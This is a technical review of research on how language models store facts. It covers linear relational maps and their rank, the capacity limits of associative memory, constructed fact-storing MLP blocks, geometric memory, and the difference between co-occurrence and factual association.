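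They tested the formula on 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. In 48% of the relations, it matched the model's answer for most subjects. For countries and their capitals, it agreed with GPT-J about 85% of the time, depending slightly on the wording. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method they tried agreed more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J gave dozens of the names correctly. The formula also worked for relations that aren't facts about the world. It matched 93% of GPT-J's superlatives, such as "largest" for "large", so linear maps aren't unique to stored facts.

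### Why some relations fit

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked these differences to the training text. For about 25 relations, they counted how often each subject appeared together with its object, then measured how well they could use the linear map to change the model's answer. This success had a correlation of 0.82 with the count of joint appearances, compared with 0.66 for the count of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

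Edits through the linear map succeeded nearly every time in OLMo-7B once subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. This threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The stage of training made little difference, since early versions of OLMo already had good linear maps for relations above the threshold. Stars and their constellations, which appeared together only about 21 times on average, were an exception to the usual link between recall and linearity. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when given examples, but edits through the linear map succeeded only 44% of the time. A model can evidently recall some rare facts in a way that one linear map doesn't capture, so studies that use only famous people and places may make recall look simpler than it is.

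Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that the subject's vector helps predict which relations a linear map will fit. They gave OLMo-3-7B neutral prompts such as "France is known for" and used a Jacobian averaged over other countries to rank words by how likely France's vector made them. They checked how high the model's answer to a specific question, such as "Paris", came in that ranking. Over 28 relations, the answer's typical position had a correlation of 0.74 with how often a linear map for the relation matched the model's answer. The map matched 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers.

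The number of possible answers also mattered. Linear maps did better than the neutral prompt predicted for the continents of landmarks, where each answer applies to 189 landmarks on average. They did worse for fathers, mothers and chief executives, where nearly every subject has a different answer. The test required a match only on the first token, and when the relation was a person's university, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people.

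Having few possible answers, such as the athletes' three sports, also limits a relation's rank, which may be why some of the best-fitting relations have a low rank. This doesn't explain all of them, since the number of subjects per answer by itself correlated only weakly with the fit (0.36). For example, the fit is excellent for capitals even though each country has a different one, but the dataset contains only 24 countries.

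### The rank of the map

A linear map needn't have low rank. The map that leaves every vector unchanged is linear and uses every dimension. The best evidence about rank in Hernandez and colleagues' study comes from their edits. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output vector o′ for a guitarist and worked backwards to find the change in Miles Davis's vector that should produce it:

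Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Using the full inverse caused a problem because inverting W means dividing by its singular values, so the smallest ones magnify any error. Suppose W has singular values 10 and 0.01, and we want to change the output by 10 in the first direction, but there is an error of 0.1 in the second. The inverse then gives a change of 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, so most of the edit is error. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the largest singular values, up to a rank they chose for each relation. With this low-rank inverse, edits succeeded 81% of the time on average.

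Edits improved as the rank rose to 256, then became less successful. Magnified errors could explain the entire decline, so it doesn't show that the model uses only 256 directions. The forward map gives a better clue because it doesn't have this problem, and it matched the model's answers about equally often at rank 256 and at higher ranks. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so about 6% of the possible rank was enough for a map that covers one relation. That is low relative to the model's width, though far above the handful of dimensions in the work on numbers.

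Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, asked how much the maps for different relations have in common. Storing these maps as full matrices, one for each of the 47 relations in GPT-J, takes about 788 million numbers. They replaced all the matrices with one small network that projects the subject's vector into a few dimensions, combines it with a short code for the relation, and expands the result into an output vector. Such networks, with fewer than a million numbers, gave more correct answers than the original maps.

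The size of these networks limits the rank. Each dimension in the projection adds 4,096 parameters, so 300 dimensions would exceed a million. The next smaller size that Christ and colleagues tried was 100, so every map in their networks with under a million parameters has a rank of at most 100, leaving aside the constant term.

They attribute this to the maps extracting general properties rather than specific relations. For some pairs of relations, the map for one worked on the subjects of the other more than 70% of the time. For instance, a map from foods to countries and a map from capital cities to countries both pick out an associated country. Maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personality traits also overlapped.

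However, the networks were trained to give the right answers, so the low rank shows how compactly these facts can be read from the vectors. The model itself may use more directions. The networks were also much less impressive on subjects they hadn't seen, answering 42% correctly on an extended set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer. Some of the compression may therefore reflect memorised training examples.

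### Weight matrices

The fourth kind of evidence comes from simplifying the model's weights. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction, which they apply after training and without any new data. We can write any weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each scaled by a singular value:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The method keeps the components with the largest singular values in a chosen matrix and deletes the rest. Sharma and colleagues found that this could often improve a model's performance significantly, and the gains sometimes included better answers to factual questions.

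The effect of a low-rank weight matrix on activations depends on which matrix it is. If an MLP block's output matrix has rank 50, everything the block adds to the residual stream lies in 50 dimensions. The residual stream can still use all its dimensions, because the other blocks add to it too. If the input matrix has rank 50, the block's neuron activations may span far more than 50 dimensions, because the nonlinear function can map a flat 50-dimensional space to a curved surface that spans more. For example, inputs on a flat circle span two dimensions, but if many ReLU neurons each respond to a different arc of the circle, their activations span many dimensions.

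An improvement after deleting small pieces suggests that those pieces were interfering with the right answer. It doesn't show that the model stored the fact in the large pieces of the same matrix, since the answer may come from other layers. Small singular values can still matter, as Xu's experiments with the final output matrix showed.

### Facts stated in the prompt

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, also found a low-dimensional structure, but for facts given in the prompt rather than learned in training. Zhou gave models short lists, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", and asked what one of the people eats.

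Zhou measured how the vector at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from Alice to Bob. The change was nearly the same for other names and foods, and it reversed when the two sentences swapped places. Zhou proposes that the vector is approximately a sum of two parts:

h ≈ c + aₚ

where c depends on the prompt and aₚ is an "address" for the fact in position p, which is the same for every prompt. In lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The vectors for questions about people like Carol were closer to the address for the second fact in at least 96% of cases.

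For lists of four facts, Zhou averaged the vectors for each position to get four templates and used the differences between them to define a three-dimensional subspace. The differences between four templates can span at most three dimensions, so the subspace's size is not itself a finding. When the question changed in new lists, the subspace contained 69% of the squared change in activity in Qwen2.5-7B, 52% in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% in Gemma-3-4B, compared with about 0.1% for a random subspace of the same size.

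The addresses also affect the answer. Adding the difference between two facts' addresses to the vector for a question about one of the facts made the model answer with the other fact's content in 84% of cases in Qwen, 54% in Gemma and 36% in Llama. Adding a random vector of the same length almost never did.

These results don't measure the rank of stored knowledge. An address indicates which item in a list the question is about, and the list supplies the content. When a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France, there is no such list. The number of dimensions could also grow with the length of the list, up to seven for eight facts, although Zhou found that later addresses lie closer together than early ones.

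### True and false statements

People also associate facts with a low-dimensional truth subspace. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that one low-rank subspace separates true statements from false ones in many subject areas. For example, a plane divides "2 + 2 = 4" from "The capital city of France is Rome".

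This subspace represents a property that facts share, not their content. We can't tell whether a statement is about arithmetic or France from which side of the plane it is on. A model could have a single truth direction and still need thousands of dimensions to represent the facts themselves.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer model to see how such a direction could arise. Each training example contained two subjects with their attributes, and either both attributes were correct or both were random, so working out whether the first attribute was correct helped the model predict the second. Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as if falsehoods occurred independently.

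The small model memorised its 512 facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a truth direction, which linearly separates true from false, appeared only after about 7,500. The paper's analysis of a simplified version suggests how this separation works. When the attribute in the text matches the one the model has stored, parts of the vector cancel, which makes it shorter. Normalisation then converts this difference in length into a linear separation.

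In larger models, the truth direction may also depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that factual and non-factual answers could swap sides along this direction in Gemma 3 27B after conversations about consciousness or chakras. The model still answered 95% of general factual questions correctly after either conversation, compared with 99% at the start, but its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36% after the conversation on that subject. The direction may therefore track what the model will assert in a given context, which can change while most stored facts remain available.

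## How many facts can fit in a low-rank representation?

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), Nichani, Lee and Bietti cite experiments in which the number of facts a transformer could store grew in proportion to its number of parameters, so a large model can hold many facts. Yet a handful of directions can be enough to predict people's birth years, and linear maps of rank 100 or less can read out the answers to dozens of relations. Whether these findings conflict depends on how the memory works and on how small a difference between two answers the rest of the model can detect.

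### A memory made of products

The simplest model of fact storage is a single matrix. Suppose that each of F facts has a key kᵢ, which stands for the question, and a value vᵢ, which stands for the answer. A linear associative memory adds up their products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Each weight in W connects one coordinate of the keys to one coordinate of the values, and it grows whenever a fact makes both large. Researchers call this a Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together.

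To recall fact j, we multiply W by its key:

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ), summing over all i other than j

If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the right value, and the rest is interference from other facts. The interference disappears if the keys are all at right angles, but only d keys can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions. The model can store more than d facts because it doesn't need to recover vⱼ exactly. It compares the result with every possible value, and the right one only has to score highest.

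Suppose the keys and values are random unit vectors in d dimensions. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The score of a wrong answer is a sum of about F terms. Nearly all of these terms are products of two such dot products, so each is about 1/d in size. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the total is about √F/d in size. The right answer scores about 1, so the memory should work as long as F is well below d².

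With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, a typical wrong answer scores about 0.1 above or below zero. The highest of 10,000 such scores is about 0.43, which is still safely below 1. With 100,000 facts, a typical wrong answer scores 0.32 and the highest about 1.5, so recall fails. The highest of F random scores is about √(2 ln F) times the typical one, and setting it equal to 1 gives

d² = 2F ln F

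*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is the exact limit for random keys and values as d becomes large, for any choice of weights. For d = 1,000, the limit is about 46,500 facts. The plain Hebbian sum needs d² to be about 8F ln F, so it stores only about 13,000 facts at the same d.

The Hebbian sum does worse because interference also leaves some right answers with unusually low scores. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) found that the best matrices avoid this by raising every right answer just above the score that the strongest competitor usually reaches. It also found that trained matrices of modest size store somewhat more than the formula predicts, because capacity approaches the predicted value only slowly as d grows.

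The logarithm comes from requiring the right answer to rank above every other answer. If later layers can choose among several candidates, the right answer only has to rank near the top. Barnfield and colleagues derived a threshold for this kind of test, and by their formula a matrix with d = 1,000 could put the right answer in the top 1% for about 120,000 facts, with rare exceptions. This may be closer to what happens at the subject's position in a transformer, where Geva and colleagues found that the eventual answer ranked only around 1,000th.

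### What a lower rank costs

If the keys fill only r of the d dimensions, their dot products rise to about 1/√r and the interference rises to √F/√(rd), so the capacity falls from about d² to about r·d, again ignoring logarithms. For d = 1,000 and r = 10, the capacity is about 10,000 facts instead of a million. If the values also fill only ten dimensions, it falls to about 100 facts.

Nichani and colleagues similarly proved that a weight matrix of rank m can store m·d associations, up to logarithmic factors. But even 10,000 facts is an optimistic estimate for ten dimensions. Among 10,000 random directions in ten dimensions, a typical key has a dot product of about 0.9 with its closest neighbour. The neighbour's answer would therefore score nearly as high as the right one, even without interference from the remaining facts.

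A moderate reduction in rank lowers capacity much less. Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the capacity of matrices whose rank is a fixed fraction of d. The last column below shows their thresholds applied to d = 1,000.

| Rank of W | Largest F ln F / d² | Facts at d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | about 46,500 |
| 500 | 0.46 | about 43,000 |
| 250 | 0.31 | about 30,000 |

Cutting the rank to a quarter loses only about a third of the facts. In the best full-rank matrix, some singular values are much larger than others, and the directions with the smallest values add little to the scores. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that matrices of reduced rank can store this many facts. Their proof that no such matrix can store more applies only to a simplified problem, in which each question has a separate set of wrong answers. Their formula also doesn't cover a rank that stays at ten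 while d grows.

All these figures are for random keys and values with arbitrary pairings. Real facts have regularities that could make them easier or harder to store.

### Many answers on a circle

An output with very low rank can still distinguish many answers. Suppose that N answers have unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, and that the model outputs the vector of the correct one. That answer scores 1 and its two neighbours each score cos(2π/N), so the margin is

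1 − cos(2π/N) ≈ 2π²/N²

The right answer gets the highest score for any N, even though the vectors span only two dimensions. But its margin over the next-highest score is 0.19 for 10 answers, 0.002 for 100 and 0.00002 for 1,000. A longer output vector scales up every score, which widens the margin. With 100 answers, the output would have to be about 400 times as long as the answer vectors to give the right answer a probability of 50%. Its direction would also have to be within 1.8 degrees of the right answer's, which is half the angle between neighbours.

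The circle shows that two dimensions can express many answers, but a two-dimensional linear memory can't store arbitrary facts. Suppose that the keys also lie on a circle. An invertible two-by-two matrix can rotate, stretch or reflect the circle, but the points stay in the same order around it or have that order reversed. If a hundred countries appear around one circle in alphabetical order and their capitals appear around another in random order, no such matrix will match them up, so the model would need a nonlinear step.

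Adding a few dimensions greatly improves the margin. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so the number of dimensions needed to keep N answers well apart grows only as log N.

### Building an MLP that stores facts

An MLP block has the required nonlinear step. Several researchers have constructed blocks that store a chosen list of facts in as few parameters as possible, rather than searching for facts in a trained model. Picking one of F possible answers takes log₂ F bits, which is about 20 bits for a million answers. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, storing F such facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F log F.

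Giving each fact its own neuron takes far more parameters than this limit. With d = 1,000, a million facts would need a million neurons and about a billion parameters. F ln F is about 14 million, which corresponds to 14,000 neurons, up to a constant factor. If training uses parameters efficiently, this is a good theoretical reason to expect facts to share neurons.

Nichani and colleagues proved that a block with m neurons can store nearly m·d facts, but their guarantee falls short of the limit by a high power of log F. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap for well-spaced answers by using an encoder to turn each key into a short code of about log F numbers and a decoder to expand the code into an output vector.

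Dugan and colleagues built the encoder from gated neurons and chose the gate weights at random. Each fact then gives one linear equation in the remaining input weights. These equations have a solution for almost any set of keys if there are at least as many weights as facts. They repeated this for every number in the code. The decoder is a random matrix, which nearly preserves the distances between answers.

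This block's output has a very low rank because it lies in about log F dimensions. The block can still store any pairing of the F keys with their answers, and its storage is close to the theoretical limit. The neurons' activations can fill many more dimensions than the output does.

A later construction from the same group puts the facts in different weights. In *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), Garcia, Liu and colleagues set both input matrices, A and G, at random and never changed them:

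MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, each computed from the input with random weights. The output matrix B is a Hebbian sum over facts, where each term is the outer product of a fact's value and the pattern of neuron activations that its key evokes. This makes B a linear associative memory whose keys are co-activation patterns. Because the input weights are random, every neuron responds to almost every key, and no neuron is dedicated to a single fact.

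The neurons help by separating similar inputs. The overlap between two activation patterns is approximately the square of the dot product between the inputs, so inputs with a dot product of 0.1 evoke patterns with an overlap of only about 0.01. For well-spread keys and values, the right answer's margin is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. This is the earlier interference formula with m·d in place of d², plus the logarithm needed to beat every wrong answer. The number of parameters again grows like F log F. Garcia and colleagues also showed that no set of activation patterns with rank m could do much better, so the rank of the neurons' activity does limit this kind of memory.

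Both constructions produce the same answers, so a test of inputs and outputs alone couldn't distinguish them. The first stores its facts in the input weights and the second in the output weights. ROME changes the output matrix, which in the first construction contains no information about which answer belongs to which key.

Garcia and colleagues also proved that we can rewrite any MLP block as a Hebbian memory if we correct for correlations between its neurons, much as ROME does with the matrix C. The rewritten memory uses the block's own outputs as its values, so it reproduces the block whatever the block has learned. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training follows a Hebbian rule or that the block stores facts.

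### Crowded keys and values

Real activations are less evenly spread than random vectors, and this reduces capacity. Dugan and colleagues measured how easily a model can tell a set of answers apart, using a quantity they call decodability. For each answer, they found the output direction that gives it the largest lead over the closest competing answer, after adjusting for the distance between the two answers' vectors. The set's decodability is the smallest of these leads. It is about 0.71 for many answers whose vectors are at right angles to one another, but only 0.03 for 100 answers whose vectors lie on a circle.

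Stretching evenly spread answer vectors much more in some directions than in others lowers both their decodability and their effective rank. In experiments that varied decodability this way, sets with lower decodability needed larger MLPs to store the same number of facts. Decodability explained more than 97% of the variation in size, both for constructed MLPs and for MLPs trained in the usual way. Rescaling the directions to equal variance made the constructed MLPs up to 32 times smaller.

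This rescaling also made the blocks harder for a transformer to use, because small changes to the input could cause large changes in the output. The keys that attention delivers to the MLP block are never exact. When Garcia and colleagues placed trained fact-storing blocks in a small transformer, the blocks could answer correctly from exact keys as soon as the margin was above zero, but the whole transformer answered reliably only once the margin was clearly larger. A transformer may therefore be unable to reliably use a circle of 100 answers, even if each answer can be read from an exact key.

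Garcia and colleagues also distinguished crowded keys, which activate facts other than the one requested, from crowded values, which make wrong answers score highly. The damage is worst when the two coincide. For example, if France and Belgium have similar keys and Paris and Brussels have similar values, the fact most likely to interfere also has the answer most easily confused with the correct one. In their formula, doubling any one of these penalties quadruples the number of parameters needed.

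These constructions show what an MLP block could do, not what a language model does. They also needed more parameters than trained blocks, about 20 times as many for Dugan and colleagues' construction and 6 to 10 times as many for the best version from Garcia and colleagues. The experiments with transformers used a single layer. Dugan and colleagues removed its residual connections and froze parts of the attention block to make it rely on the MLP block. As Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, the attention block could otherwise have stored the facts. Nichani and colleagues had already proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either block.

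### Geometric memory

The calculations so far connect vectors for people and places that are fixed in advance. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that models also rearrange the vectors themselves, and call the result geometric memory. In the simplest form of geometric memory, the model scores a connection between two items by the dot product of their vectors, with no matrix of stored pairs in between.

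Their main experiment used a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length start from one central node. They trained a transformer to recall each node's neighbours, so each link was a small fact. They also trained it on a harder task, which was to name the first node after the centre on a path, given the node at the path's far end. For a quarter of the paths, they trained the model only on the individual links.

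The transformer answered the question for withheld paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, even though its training included no help with the intermediate steps. Mamba, which has no attention, also succeeded.

An associative memory can store all the links, but answering this question with them means looking up the previous node, then the one before it, for up to ten steps. The model would have to learn the entire chain of lookups before its answers improved, because a partly correct chain still ends at the wrong node. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that the difficulty of learning the chain should grow exponentially with the length of the path. This is an informal argument rather than a proof for transformers, but they supported it with an experiment. When they froze the node vectors, models could still memorise the links of small graphs but failed to learn the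 chained lookup.

When the model could adjust the vectors, nodes on the same path ended up close together. The model could then replace the long chain with one step, finding the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matched that of the far end. This arrangement appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on individual links, so training on the harder question hadn't caused it.

Lack of space also doesn't explain why the models learn a geometric memory instead of an associative one. They had enough parameters for an associative memory, which formed in two training steps on small graphs, while the geometric memory took about 100. For sparse graphs such as these, the geometric memory isn't much more compact either. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave the question open.

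Their simplest model suggests a connection with low rank. It had only an input layer and an output layer, which shared vectors. When they trained it on the links of a ring of nodes, it used just two of its 100 dimensions and arranged the nodes in a circle. The strongest directions in such a model represent the graph's overall shape, while the weaker ones carry local detail. Keeping only the strongest directions makes distant relationships easy to read but recall of individual links less exact.

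The bias towards few dimensions was weaker in deeper models. Noroozizadeh and colleagues think that transformers mix associative and geometric memory, and their broader definition of geometric memory includes versions that use every dimension. They also accept that associative memory is enough to explain recall of unconnected facts. Low-rank geometry is therefore more plausible for facts like borders between countries, which form a network that a map can summarise, than for unconnected facts like people's phone numbers.

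### Co-occurrence is something else

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the links in their training data as co-occurrences, meaning that words appear together in text. Co-activation instead means that units inside a model are active together. A model may learn from co-occurrence even if co-activation doesn't reveal what it learned.

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) trained existing models on invented facts in two ways. One set of texts stated each fact directly, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The other set implied it. For example, a text might assign a colour to each of several cities, then give the capital of Andoria the same colour as Copperton. The other cities appear with Andoria just as often, so counting words doesn't reveal the answer.

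After training on the direct statements, the models gave the city's name almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". They had learned that the words go together but had learned little of what the sentence asserted. Llama 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly after either kind of training. On questions that required combining two facts, its accuracy was 39% after training on the direct statements and 93% after training on the indirect texts.

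Zhang and colleagues then undid the weight changes one layer at a time. After training on direct statements, the models' ability to answer simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. Knowledge that the models could use in reasoning depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever texts they had trained on. The experiments added small sets of facts to models that were already trained, so original training may distribute facts differently.

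Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many neurons or dimensions either kind of learning used. Both could involve many neurons active together, so finding a co-activation pattern behind "Copperton" doesn't show whether the model has learned a usable fact or has only learned to put certain words together.

### A shared part and a specific part

Many facts could fit in a low-dimensional structure if the activity for each fact had two parts. A low-rank part, shared by all facts with the same relation, would indicate whether the question is about, say, a capital or a birthplace. A higher-rank part would identify the subject. With 50 relations and 100,000 subjects, the shared parts could span at most 50 dimensions, and the subject-specific parts could use the remaining dimensions.

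Such a mixture could look low-rank or high-rank depending on the measure. Suppose the shared part varies along 10 directions with a standard deviation of 10, and the specific part along 1,000 directions with a standard deviation of 1. The effective rank is about 890, but the participation ratio is only about 40. Half the variance lies in the 10 shared directions, which don't identify the person whose birthplace is in question.

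The capacity calculations give some reason to expect that the fact-specific part of the representation has many dimensions. If one linear memory with 1,000 output dimensions holds 100,000 arbitrary facts, its keys must span at least 100 dimensions, and more once we include the logarithmic factor. A model could lower this requirement by spreading its facts over many layers or by exploiting regularities among the facts.

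Evidence from training is consistent with the two parts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each answer was, and their performance then stalled at the level achievable from those frequencies alone. They learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, which lasted longer when there were more people. Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model goes through a similar stage, in which its answers depend only on the relation.

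*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found a corresponding division among the attention heads of trained models. For prompts about an athlete's sport, relation heads attended to the words that ask for a sport and raised the scores of many sports. Subject heads attended to the name and raised the scores of that person's attributes, including irrelevant ones. These contributions add up, so an answer that receives both can get the highest score. The components that Deng and colleagues found for countries and relations are consistent with this account.

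The idea that the shared part has low rank and the specific part has high rank is still a conjecture. None of this work measured the rank of either part. The order in which a model learns things doesn't show that it later represents them separately, and attention heads may divide the task differently from MLP neurons.

A simple sum also can't account for every fact. For example, Karl Popper was born in Vienna and died in London. If the subject part raises both cities equally and the relation part raises all cities equally, Vienna and London get the same score whether the question is about his birth or his death. Some component has to respond to the subject and the relation together. Some of the heads in *Summing Up the Facts* attend to both, and an MLP block could also combine them. Nichani and colleagues' analysis avoids this problem by assuming that no two relations share any answers.

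A direct test would record activations for many subjects and relations and subtract each relation's average. If the conjecture is right, a few directions should separate these averages, and the remainders should have a much higher participation ratio than the original activations. If we keep only the shared directions, the model should still name a city when asked for a birthplace, but usually the wrong one. Pairs such as Vienna and London would then show how much of the answer depends on an interaction between the two parts.
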